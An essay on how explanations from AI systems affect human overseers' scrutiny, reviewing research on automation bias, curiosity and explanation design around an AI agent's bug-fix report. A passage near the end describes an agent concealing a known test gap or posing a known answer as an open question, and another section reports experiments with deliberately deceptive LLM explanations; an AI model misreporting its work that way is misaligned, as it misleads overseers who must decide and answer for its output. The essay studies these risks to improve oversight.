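# Should explanations to AI overseers provoke questions rather than settle them?

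## What overseers are asked to do, and the argument for leaving questions open

Human overseers monitor an AI system's outputs or actions and can reject, correct or stop them. They seldom receive an output without some explanation. A medical tool marks the part of a scan that triggered its warning, and a coding agent sends a written account along with its changes. Designers add such explanations largely to help people catch mistakes. But an explanation can also cause closure, the state in which a person regards a question as answered and stops looking into it. If this happens before the overseer has checked anything, the explanation has hindered the oversight it was meant to support. Some researchers therefore propose interfaces that present overseers with questions and leave the answers to them.

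*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller definition of oversight, which grew out of a cross-disciplinary seminar in 2025. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor how the system runs and what it produces, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight works to the extent that it makes harms rarer and less severe, so an overseer who reads every line and still lets the faulty ones through has achieved nothing by that measure. To intervene, overseers need enough understanding to recognise that something is wrong and enough control to do something about it.

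Oversight can require more or less of a person. In a handover, someone takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection means spotting an inadequate output and deciding whether to override it. For what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, the overseer must correct wrong outputs and also leave right ones alone, ideally so that the person and AI together do better than either would separately. Explanations matter most for error detection and synergy. Both depend on scrutiny, which means checking that could reveal an error if there were one. Scrolling to the bottom of a page and clicking "approve" doesn't meet that definition, even if it takes a long time.

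### Where oversight happens, and what an explanation is there

Developers of language models pay people to rate outputs. A rater picks the better of two answers to the same question, or scores a single answer against a list of requirements, and the developer uses the ratings to train or evaluate the model. The explanation is usually part of the output being rated, such as the working in a maths solution or the reasons given for a conclusion. Sometimes it is a critique by a second model. Passing a wrong answer because its working looks orderly may do no immediate harm, but training on that rating rewards the error.

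Checking recommendations is the more familiar arrangement, in which the AI proposes and a person decides. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. It highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage, and a radiologist or emergency doctor makes the diagnosis. The probability is the tool's verdict, while the highlighting is part of the explanation because it shows the doctor where to look. In other tools, the explanation is a list of the facts that pushed a prediction up or down. *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2026) uses a system of this sort for chronic low back pain. The system predicts how well each of three treatments would work for a patient, based on facts such as age, earlier surgery and whether the patient expects to recover.

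An AI agent carries out a task of many steps by itself, running commands and editing files, and its overseer approves or refuses its actions. Claude Code, a coding agent, originally asked the user before each command or file change by default, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The explanation the user saw was little more than the command itself. Anthropic later added a mode in which the agent explains its whole plan in advance for the user to edit and approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans. Most of those single actions are probably routine and safe, so the difference is not a reliable measure of attention, though Anthropic also takes it as a sign that many people approve by reflex.

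In August 2026 Anthropic began handing most of these small approvals to an automated check, which lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. Engineers at the robotics company Nuro let research agents run overnight this way and review the finished changes in the morning. The explanation that matters for overseers like them is the agent's report on its finished work.

### Overreliance, underreliance, automation bias and complacency

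Overreliance is accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting or ignoring an output that is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026) define the terms this way in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers. If the CT tool rates a scan as clear when the patient has a small bleed, and the radiologist signs it off, she has overrelied on the tool. If it flags a real bleed and she dismisses it as a flaw in the image, she has underrelied. The distinction is older than current systems, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recounts that Parasuraman and Riley wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation in 1997.

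Both terms describe what people do, which may not match how much they trust the system. A radiologist with a long queue may distrust the tool and still sign off on its results. An observer also has to know the right answer to apply either term. Someone who accepts every output of a tool that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, but will have over-relied on the tool in the other 5% of cases.

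Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. The radiologist shows it when she reads the scan alone and notes a bleed, sees the tool report a low probability, and deletes her note without looking at the image again. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, describes measuring this bias by counting the correct first judgements that people abandon for a wrong output from the system. Counting all accepted errors would include some with other causes. For example, a colleague who carefully checks every slice of the scan and agrees with the tool because the bleed is almost invisible has also over-relied on it, but without automation bias.

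Automation bias can also lead a person to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists both kinds of error for older automation in aviation and monitoring work, and cites evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis.

Complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system that has usually worked. After the tool has been right on three hundred scans, the radiologist opens only a few slices of any scan it rates as clear. The next rating may well be correct, in which case she has not over-relied on the tool, but she has still become complacent. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments up to that time, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part. Roughly, complacency concerns how much a person looks,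 while automation bias concerns what the person does with the recommendation.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

European law now contains one of these terms, "automation bias". Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page has the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and halt the system. Under paragraph 4(b), they must also be able to "remain aware" that people may tend to follow the system's output automatically or trust it too much, and the term "automation bias" appears there in brackets.

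The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, set two dates for the high-risk rules, Article 14 among them:

- 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas that Annex III lists, which include education, asylum and criminal proceedings
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under the safety laws in Annex I

An ordinary coding assistant would probably fall outside both groups. Legislators postponed the rules partly because the technical standards on how companies should comply were late. By October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), as updated that month.

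So providers get little guidance on how to keep an overseer "aware". In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) see a considerable risk that companies will read the paragraph as a duty to post a notice. They argue for a stricter reading, under which providers must take effective measures to make the bias less likely. The 2010 review gives them some support, since it concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier also note that providers control the interface but not the overseer's workload or tiredness, which contribute to the bias too. They warn that people whom an interface has taught to doubt the system may overcorrect and discount its correct outputs.

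### One bug fix, two reports

One measure a provider could build into the interface is a report that leaves something open. Suppose some dates in a company's customer database come out a day late. An AI agent finds the fault, rewrites a few lines of code and runs the tests, which all pass. A developer must now decide whether to merge the change into the company's working software. She receives one of two reports.

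> Version A: The date bug is fixed and all tests pass. The fix is complete and safe to merge.

> Version B: The date bug is fixed in the reported cases and all tests pass. No test covers dates before 1970. Does any customer record have a date that early?

The year matters because many programs store a moment as the number of seconds since the start of 1 January 1970. Earlier moments are negative numbers, which can break code that works for positive ones. Suppose the new code finds the day by dividing the seconds by 86,400, the length of a day, and dropping the fraction. Noon on 31 December 1969 is −43,200 seconds, or minus half a day. Dropping the fraction gives day 0, which is 1 January 1970, a day late. Rounding down would have correctly given day −1. A fix with this error would pass all the company's tests, and the developer can't learn from either report whether the error is there. To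 scrutinize the fix in the full sense, she could look up the oldest date in the database and run the new code on it, which would give her the answer in a few minutes.

Version B contains a deliberate gap, something that an interface leaves open on purpose so that the overseer will look into it. This one is a marked gap, because the report points it out. A report that stated only that all tests pass would also leave the older dates open, but the developer would have no way of noticing the omission and so no reason to check.

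Version B drops the verdict "safe to merge", adds a fact about the tests and ends on a question. If developers who read it caught more faults, any of these changes could be the reason. The changes also don't have to go together, since a report could state the missing test and still give a verdict. And Version B can only be written if the agent, or some tool that tracks which cases the tests cover, has already found the weak spot.

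### The argument in five premises

Fischer and colleagues make an argument similar to the one for version B. They write that an explanation leads backwards from the system's result to the data behind it, while the person deciding needs to reason forwards, towards the options and their consequences. A question gives no answer, so the person has to form their own judgement. They add that explanations have increased overreliance in some experiments. Their design is more cautious than version B because it keeps the treatment predictions on the screen and puts questions beside them. One question is whether the patient's expectation of recovery could change from "no" to "yes", which would raise the predicted effectiveness of surgery from 23.40% to 46.32%.

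Spelled out for the developer and her bug fix, the full argument needs five premises.

1. A complete explanation lowers scrutiny. The developer who reads version A examines the change less closely than she would have with a less finished explanation, or with none. "Complete" here means complete in the reader's eyes; version A leaves out the older dates and can still seem to cover everything.
2. A gap that the overseer notices raises scrutiny. On reading version B she goes to the database or the code, where she would otherwise have merged the change or given it a glance. Typing "probably not" under the question would not count.
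3. The added scrutiny finds errors. The extra checking has to reach the place where the fault is. A developer who spends ten minutes on dates before 1970 and misses a time-zone mistake two lines further down has worked harder and caught nothing.
4. The effect lasts when the system is usually right. If 98 of every 100 fixes are sound, nearly every question she follows up will end in the discovery that all was well. She must go on following them up regardless.
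5. The gain is worth its cost. Questions take time on sound fixes as well as faulty ones, they may lead her to hold back changes that were fine, and a steady stream of them may wear her out. The errors she catches have to outweigh all of that.

The argument fails without the premise that added scrutiny finds errors, because version B would then take up the developer's time and leave the same faults in the software. If complete explanations don't reduce scrutiny, version B could still be the better report, since a marked gap might prompt more checking than usual. Whether the effect lasts is crucial for a developer who reads forty reports a week but hardly matters for someone who approves a single large change.

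## How a satisfying explanation can end inquiry

The argument for version B assumes that a complete explanation lowers scrutiny. If so, something must make the developer stop looking once she has read version A. Philosophers and psychologists suggest that this could be the feeling of having understood. People use this feeling to judge when they have thought enough, but they can have it while understanding very little.

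### The feeling of understanding

A person who understands something grasps how its parts connect and can use that to predict what it will do. Someone who understood the faulty date fix could work out, without running it, which day it would give for noon on 31 December 1969. A feeling of understanding normally accompanies this ability. *The Seductions of Clarity*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021), calls this feeling the sense of clarity. A developer may get this feeling from version A without knowing what the new code does to a negative number.

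Nguyen cites the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who compared the moment of understanding to an orgasm and meant it fairly literally. Sexual pleasure rewards behaviour that tends to produce children, whether or not a child results. In Gopnik's view, the pleasure of an explanation likewise rewards a drive to find causes, and people can enjoy it even when their theory is wrong. Trout notes in *Start Making Sense* that the medieval theory that foul air causes disease gave people a sense of understanding for a time.

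In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, Trout argues that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, although scientists and laypeople take it as a sign of one. He attributes the feeling partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight bias, the tendency of people who hear an answer to think they more or less knew it already.

Nguyen points out that nobody has time to investigate everything fully, so people need a quick way to tell when they can move on. He suggests that they keep investigating while they feel confused and stop when things feel clear. He considers this a sensible rule for someone with limited time, and cites Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach's analysis of a related habit, believing ideas that are easy to take in. They found that the habit works well as long as most of the statements a person encounters are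 true. An overseer of a reliable AI is in that position, so stopping at a clear report will usually serve her well, but it will fail her when a fix is faulty and the report on it is just as clear.

According to Nguyen, Trout advises scientists to ignore the feeling and judge a theory by whether it makes good predictions. Nguyen replies that this may suit a research community that works over generations, but that people making everyday decisions need something cruder. The developer with forty reports a week is closer to the second group. Still, she can sometimes follow Trout's advice with little effort, as when checking the oldest date in the database.

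An explanation that seems clear can also end inquiry even if its clarity would not survive a close look. A writer who doesn't care about accuracy can make an account clearer than the facts allow. Nguyen's examples are conspiracy theories and bureaucratic scoring systems. He does not discuss AI, but he argues that misleading clarity can arise without anyone intending it. That could happen in the training of language models, if raters reward answers for feeling clear.

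Nguyen calls his central claim a supposition. He defends it by showing how much it would explain, and says it needs more empirical work.

### Sewing machines and a squeaking toy

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil measured how much people can overestimate their own understanding. Their first participants, 16 graduate students at Yale, rated how well they understood various devices on a seven-point scale, wrote detailed explanations of how some of them worked, and then rated themselves again. Edge's *What Scientific Term or Concept Ought to Be More Widely Known?* (2017) gives sewing machines, crossbows and mobile phones as examples, and reports that the ratings dropped dramatically in repeated studies. Rozenblit and Keil named the effect the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge, such as facts, procedures and stories.

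Between the two ratings, the participants had learned nothing new about crossbows except how little they could write down about them. Writing may not even be necessary. The Psychologist describes a later experiment in which people spent a few seconds reflecting on whether they could explain an object to an expert step by step, with no gaps. This lowered their ratings almost as much as typing out a full explanation did, while reflecting on their "understanding" in general had far less effect. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argues that scientists, as well as laypeople, overestimate how detailed and coherent their understanding is.

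These experiments show that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to how much people understand. Nguyen's argument also depends on that feeling leading people to inquire less. The participants were judging knowledge they already had, and the researchers did not record whether those who felt sure went on to check less.

Elizabeth Bonawitz, Patrick Shafto and colleagues came closer to that in 2011, when they looked at how children explore a toy after an adult has shown them something about it. They worked with 85 preschoolers at a science museum. The toy had four functions to discover: it could squeak, light up and play music, and it had a hidden mirror. Each child saw one of four introductions:

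- The experimenter said she would show how the toy worked, and pulled a tube to make it squeak.
- She gave the same demonstration but broke off straight afterwards, saying that she had to go and do something else.
- She acted as if she had just found the toy, and made it squeak apparently by accident.
- She drew attention to the toy without showing any function.

She then left the child to play. The children who had received the full lesson tried fewer kinds of action than the others and found fewer of the remaining functions.

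Their behaviour made sense, because a teacher who knows a toy and sets out to show how it works would presumably show everything of interest. If she stops after the squeak, there is probably nothing else to find. The children whose lesson was interrupted saw the same squeak but had no reason to think this, and they explored more. An overseer who reads "The fix is complete and safe to merge" can infer, like the fully taught children, that there is probably nothing else to find. The interrupted lesson is more like version B, because its audience can tell that something is missing.

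The experiment is only partly comparable to overseeing an AI agent, because the children were playing, had no mistake to catch and lost nothing by stopping. A developer knows that the agent can be wrong and that checking it is her job. Still, the experiment comes closer than any other in this section to comparing a finished explanation with a visibly unfinished one.

### What people do with an AI's explanation

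In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on overseers who were about as good at the task as the AI. In many earlier studies the AI was much better than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more, including blind trust, would have raised their accuracy.

The researchers recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two, participants judged whether a beer or book review was mostly positive or negative. In the third, they answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest saw an explanation as well. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer, and for the LSAT questions it was a short written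 argument.

Adding explanations did not make people more accurate overall. On the beer reviews, people got 82% right working alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Chance could easily explain the one-point difference. People accepted the AI's answer more often when it came with an explanation, whether or not the answer was right. This made them more accurate when the AI was right and, on the beer reviews and LSAT questions, less accurate when it was wrong.

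An average can easily hide such a change. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews and wrong on 8, so a rise of one percentage point in accuracy on the 42 would cancel a fall of five points on the 8. That result would be bad for an overseer, whose job is to catch the 8 errors.

An explanation might lead people to stop reading too early. One of the book reviews opened with praise but ended negatively, and the AI wrongly classified it as positive. Versions of the interface that explained only the AI's own answer would highlight only the praise. Bansal and colleagues suspected, from a pilot study, that people shown only supporting passages could easily stop at the praise and miss the ending. So they also tried highlighting the best evidence for the other answer when the AI was unsure. People then agreed less with the AI's doubtful answers, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

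People also liked explanations that didn't measurably help them. Among people judging beer reviews, those who saw explanations by a human expert were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence, but 70% of the first group rated the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of the second.

The book reviews were an exception to the main result, because highlights supporting the AI's answer improved accuracy by about 5% on the cases the AI got wrong. Most people could spot these mistakes on their own, and the interface told them after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues think participants may have learned to discount the AI.

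Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, studied the effect of false explanations. In their experiment, 589 people rated news headlines from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). An AI then labeled each headline true or false, sometimes wrongly, and people could change their rating. Half the design used only these labels, while the other half added reasons written by GPT-3, an early language model that the researchers had prompted to argue for either the right label or the wrong one.

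A wrong label had a large effect by itself, raising belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowering belief in true ones by 1.72. Giving reasons for the wrong label increased both effects, by 0.32 points for false headlines and 0.72 for true ones.

Doing better on a test of resisting quick, intuitive answers did not clearly protect participants. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic believed false headlines slightly more when the AI argued for them. But they rated their own knowledge, and the work on crossbows gives some reason to distrust such ratings.

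Danry and colleagues also found deceptive explanations more persuasive than honest ones. This result is weaker evidence than it sounds because they measured how far people changed their ratings, and someone who already thinks a headline is false has little reason to change their rating when an honest AI agrees.

The researchers sorted the deceptive explanations by whether they were logically valid, meaning that the reason would establish the label if it were true. Suppose an AI labels the false headline "City bans bicycles from centre" as true. "The council voted last week to prohibit them" is a valid reason, even though no such vote took place. "Cyclists there often ignore red lights" is invalid, because it could be true without any ban. For false headlines, belief ratings were 0.35 points lower with invalid explanations than with valid ones, so some readers apparently noticed that the reason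 didn't support the label.

MIT Media Lab's summary of the study, *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), describes this as a general weakness of invalid explanations, but the figures don't support that. When the AI called a true headline false, an invalid explanation did not significantly change belief, and the estimated damage was slightly greater.

Someone checking an AI report can find an irrelevant reason by reading the report carefully, but a relevant, false reason looks the same as a true one until she consults an outside source. Danry and colleagues gave their participants no such source, so the experiment measured how persuasive the explanations were. It couldn't show whether reading them would have led people to check less.

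Warren, Shklovski and colleagues measured that more directly in *Show me the evidence* (2026) by recording whether people opened the documents behind an AI's verdict. Co-author Jingyi Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), also includes the experiment.

Each of 208 participants saw eight claims, for example that a windmill never produces as much energy as its builders put into it. The AI gave a verdict and stated its certainty as a percentage, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two evidence documents on the same screen with one click. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict, others saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the rest saw no explanation. All participants then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

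| Group | Opened all the evidence | Used the AI's prediction when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 83% | 36% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 57% | 39% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 55% | 32% |

People did look at less evidence once they had an explanation, as the premise about complete explanations predicts, but they did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts. Perhaps they didn't need the second document. The explanations referred to particular passages of the evidence, so a reader could see that an explanation didn't fit by comparing it with one document. Some participants reported catching errors in the AI's logic this way.

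The conditions also encouraged people to check, because the AI was wrong half the time and opening a document took one click. Warren and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier question-answering experiment, where the sources were links to outside websites and people clicked on at least one only 22–28% of the time. Warren and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that explanations reduce checking, but it gives no evidence that people caught fewer errors as a result.

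### When checking becomes cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) present the best evidence against the premise in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They showed that a full explanation can help people catch more of an AI's mistakes, and they offer an account of when this should happen.

In their view, people who accept a wrong answer are often making a choice about effort, although they need not make it consciously. They can rely on the AI, which takes almost no effort but will sometimes give them a wrong answer. Or they can engage with the task, either by solving it themselves or by verifying the AI's answer. They choose whichever seems to offer more for the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues put this in words, but a simplified version fits in one line. Checking is worthwhile when

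p × B > C

where p is the chance that the AI is wrong, B is what the person gains from a right answer, and C is the cost of checking, including effort. The formula assumes that checking always leads to the right answer. If the AI is wrong one time in five and a right answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth up to 10 cents' worth of effort. If a right answer earns one cent, it is worth a fifth of a cent.

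An explanation helps if it lowers C. But a person can always ignore it and do the task alone, so C is the smaller of two costs:

C = min(cost of doing the task, cost of checking through the explanation)

If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, the explanation doesn't make the AI's answer easier to check, and overreliance should stay the same. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why explanations failed to help in many earlier experiments. For instance, checking a written argument about a passage can take about as much effort as answering the question from the passage itself.

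The researchers tested the idea with mazes because they could adjust the difficulty. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was correct about 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

The first study had 340 participants. In small mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the highlighted route made no difference, presumably because people could solve the maze at a glance. It made no clear difference at 25 by 25 either, although the researchers had predicted one. At 50 by 50, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits and answered correctly more often overall. Checking whether a coloured line crosses a wall is much less work than solving a maze of that size.

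In the second study, the researchers gave new participants written directions for the same route ("left, up, right" and so on). The directions contained all the information in the highlight, but participants had to trace the route through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the highlighted route, and about as many as people who had no explanation. The content of an explanation may therefore matter less than how much work it takes to test it.

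A third study, with 31 new participants, made the AI's errors harder to miss. In one version, the highlight turned blue after the route crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. In the other, the route stopped at the wall. The 16 people who saw this version accepted fewer wrong exits than people who saw no route. They also seemed to accept slightly fewer than people who saw the full highlighted route, but the uncertainty was too large to tell.

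The unfinished route is not a good test of a deliberate gap, because the gap appeared exactly where the AI had gone wrong. An AI that knew where its mistake was could have corrected its answer.

The fourth study varied how much people gained by checking. Among 114 people solving large mazes, overreliance was lower when a right answer paid 50 cents than when it paid one cent. The highlighted route again reduced overreliance. In a final study, 76 people valued explanations more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to understand.

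These results rule out the general claim that a complete explanation lowers scrutiny. A highlighted route is a complete explanation of an exit, and it helped people find errors. But mazes are an unusually favourable case. A route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, and no such route exists for a wrong exit. Anyone with enough patience can check whether a route crosses a wall. Few explanations of a medical prediction or a software change provide a proof that can be checked like this.

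The effort account also leaves part of the LSAT result unexplained. If checking an argument takes as much effort as answering the question, the argument should make no difference. But Bansal and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments for its answer were less accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Something in the explanation must have made the wrong answer more attractive, and the sense of clarity Nguyen describes is a reasonable guess. The written directions in the maze experiment had no such effect, but a list of turns is not persuasive writing.

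### Explanations that fit right and wrong answers equally well

The LSAT arguments show most clearly what makes an explanation likely to end inquiry too early. One of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every answer option that needed one, including the wrong ones, and kept them similar in tone and length. A good-sounding argument was therefore weak evidence that the AI was right. Highlights on a review have a similar weakness, because a mixed review contains words of praise whatever its overall verdict. Explanations like these give readers reasons to agree, but readers can test them only by doing most of the task themselves.

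An explanation makes checking easier when a wrong answer produces a visible error in the explanation, and when looking for that error takes less work than doing the task. The highlighted route meets both conditions. The explanations in the fact-checking experiment partly met them, because they pointed to passages that people could open and compare.

The agent that fixed the date bug could write either kind of explanation. It might report, "The old code assigned some times to the wrong day. The new code converts each time to a whole number of days, so every date now comes out correctly." This is clear, but it would fit a correct fix as well as it fits the faulty one. The agent could instead list a few times next to the dates the new code gives for them. If the list shows noon on 31 December 1969 becoming 1 January 1970, the developer can see the error in seconds without opening the code.

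But the list helps only if the agent thought to include a time before 1970. If it didn't, the developer will see a column of correct dates, check them quickly and reasonably feel that she has verified the fix. Unlike a route through a maze, which covers the whole question, a list of examples covers only the cases on it. Better evidence can therefore also end inquiry too early if she can't tell from the report which cases the evidence leaves out.

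## Curiosity, and which gaps people try to fill

The argument for version B also assumes that an overseer who notices a gap will look more closely. The children whose toy lesson broke off early explored more, but they had a toy in front of them and nothing else to do. A developer with forty reports to read could see the question about dates before 1970 and merge the change anyway. She is more likely to look into it if the question makes her curious.

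### The information gap

*The psychology of curiosity* (Loewenstein, 1994) describes curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that comes from perceiving a gap between what one knows and what one wants to know. Ignorance alone isn't enough to produce it. Few people know how many steps the Eiffel Tower has, and hardly any of them mind until someone asks. Loewenstein wanted his theory to explain why curiosity can be intense but short-lived, why it goes with impulsive behaviour, and why the answer so often disappoints. These traits are a problem if safety checks depend on curiosity, because the developer would have to act on it before it passed, and most of the answers would be dull.

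*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that the term "information gap" is rather loose. The paper tightens it with the philosopher Ilhan Inan's idea that a curious person can describe something she can't yet identify. "The oldest date in the customer database" is one such description, and from it the developer knows what to look up.

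Golman and Loewenstein (2014) turned the theory into mathematics in *Curiosity, Information Gaps, and the Utility of Knowledge*. They assume that a person can have only a limited number of questions in mind at once. They call these questions activated, and the ones she could ask but hasn't thought of latent. She can therefore know an answer, know that she doesn't know it, or be unaware that there is a question. An information gap is an activated question without a known answer. The attention each activated question gets depends on how important, salient and surprising it is.

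Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, gives the size of a gap. If p is the chance that a fix is faulty, the uncertainty in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

| Chance that the fix is faulty | Uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 20% | 0.72 bits |
| 5% | 0.29 bits |
| 2% | 0.14 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits |

Curiosity about a question is roughly its entropy, or the uncertainty about its answer, multiplied by the attention it gets. If 98 of every 100 fixes are sound, the developer starts each report with about a seventh of the uncertainty of a coin toss. She may feel little curiosity without being lazy or careless, because she is right that the fix is probably sound.

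Version B could change this in two ways. It draws some attention to a question that would otherwise have stayed latent. Learning that no test covers older dates may also raise her estimate of the risk. If that estimate goes from 2% to 20%, her uncertainty rises fivefold. But if the agent ends every report with a question and 98 in 100 fixes are still sound, she will learn that a question is little evidence of risk, and her uncertainty will fall back to 0.14 bits.

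### Trivia questions and stolen gold

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2009) tested the link between uncertainty and curiosity in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*. They showed 19 students at Caltech 40 trivia questions. The students silently guessed each answer, rated their curiosity about it and rated how confident they were in the guess. Curiosity was highest at a confidence of about 50% and lower at both ends. The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings:

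curiosity = −0.49 − 0.39P + 4.77P(1 − P)

Here P is confidence, and curiosity is measured in standard deviations from the student's own average. On the curve, curiosity is about half a standard deviation above average at 50% confidence and about 0.6 below at 95%.

Only the upper half of the curve applies to oversight, and it fits the prediction that people who feel nearly sure lose interest. The lower half doesn't apply because someone with no confidence in a trivia guess has no idea of the answer, whereas a developer with no confidence in a fix thinks it is broken and will reject it.

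In a further experiment, Kang and colleagues tested whether curious people would give something up for an answer. Ten students could spend scarce tokens to see an answer, and 20 others could wait for it. Both groups spent more tokens or time on the questions that made them curious. This is closer to what an overseer does, although the students were given answers they could trust, while the developer would have to work hers out.

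Later results are more mixed. *The limits of curiosity?* cites several experiments in which people grew more curious as their confidence rose, perhaps because they wanted to see that they had been right. In *Reliable retrieval is intrinsically rewarding*, people recalled pairs of words, and their confidence did not reliably predict either their curiosity or their requests for feedback. Wanting to confirm a guess might help the overseer of a reliable system, if the overseer still wants to when it means running code on an old date, which takes effort, unlike turning over a quiz card.

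Uncertainty may matter less than what a person expects to gain from the answer. Emily Liquin and Tania Lombrozo's *A functional approach to explanation-seeking curiosity* (2020) reports three studies with nearly 900 participants. People rated how curious they were about "why" questions from internet forums, such as why food turns black when it burns. Their curiosity depended most on whether they expected to learn something and to find it useful. Liquin and Lombrozo's later review, *Explanation Is Effective Because It Is Selective* (2023), gives the example of a baker who may wonder why a piecrust is soggy but not why the clock reads 1:37.

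In *Quantifying Curiosity*, Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo separated these influences with a game in which 101 people supervised miners and tried to learn which of two mines produced more gold. In 30% of rounds, a bandit stole the gold and left rocks. A player who saw rocks couldn't tell whether the bandit had come or the mine had produced no gold. After every round, players rated how curious they were about the bandit. The researchers calculated how surprising each result was, how uncertain a player should be about the bandit, and how much the truth about the bandit would teach the player about the mine. The amount a player could expect to learn about the mine explained 31% of the variation in curiosity by itself. Uncertainty about the bandit explained 16%, and surprise explained 15% at most.

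Part of this result is probably trivial, because gold proved that no bandit had come, which left nothing to be curious about in those rounds. Still, the result suggests why one question might interest a developer more than another. The answer to "Does any customer record have a date that early?" concerns one fix. If she also expects the answer to show whether the agent handles old dates properly in general, she has more reason to look, because it is then relevant to every later report about dates.

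### Marked gaps, omissions, vagueness and concealment

A report on the date fix can leave the older dates open in several ways, and the differences matter for both curiosity and honesty.

| | Wording after "All tests pass" | What the agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| Marked gap | "No test covers dates before 1970. Does any customer record have a date that early?" | The tests leave out older dates |
| Unnoticed omission | Nothing | It has not considered older dates |
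| Vagueness | "Some unusual dates may still cause problems." | Possibly nothing in particular |
| Concealment | Nothing | The tests leave out older dates |

In Golman and Loewenstein's terms, the marked gap is an activated question. The omission leaves the question latent, and a latent question cannot make the developer curious. An experienced developer may think of 1970 herself, but then her curiosity comes from what she already knows, not from the report.

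The vague sentence points to a gap but doesn't describe anything she could look up, so she would have to come up with a specific question herself before she could investigate. The sentence would also be true of almost any change to date code, so it shouldn't alter her estimate of the risk.

The developer can't tell omission from concealment, because both produce the same report. But concealment wrongs her, because she has to answer for the merge and the agent has withheld a fact she would want before deciding. Concealment is also a poor way to keep overseers alert, even if it teaches them to look for what is missing. An overseer who doesn't find the missing fact approves a fault that the agent could have warned her about, and one who does has good reason to doubt every other report.

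An agent can conceal things with questions too. If it has already searched the database and found a record from 1962, asking "Does any customer record have a date that early?" misleads her by presenting a known answer as unknown. The agent could still withhold the answer honestly by telling her that it has one.

### Surprise, explain, reward

The closest precedent for version B is more than twenty years old. Margaret Burnett's group at Oregon State University wanted ordinary spreadsheet users to find more of their own errors. One tool was the assertion, a range of values that a cell may take. Even professional programmers tend to avoid assertions, so the group tried to make users curious about them. Wilson, Burnett and colleagues (2003) describe this strategy, surprise-explain-reward, in *Harnessing Curiosity to Increase Correctness in End-User Programming*.

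Suppose a payroll spreadsheet has a cell for the hours an employee worked on Monday. When the user clicks a button for help with testing, the program tries some values and then displays a guessed range for the cell, such as −1 to 0. Nobody works negative hours, but the guess is bad on purpose because a worse guess is more surprising. If the user points at the range, a short note says that the computer wonders whether this would be a good range and suggests correcting it to protect against bad values. The researchers worded the note tentatively because some users think computers are always right.

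The reward comes after she changes the range to 0–8. If the cell still contains −1, the program circles it in red. The program also carries her ranges through the formulas. With 0–8 hours for each of five weekdays, the weekly total should be between 0 and 40. A formula that counts Tuesday twice gives 0–48 instead. If she has entered 0–40 for the total, the ranges conflict and the program circles both in red.

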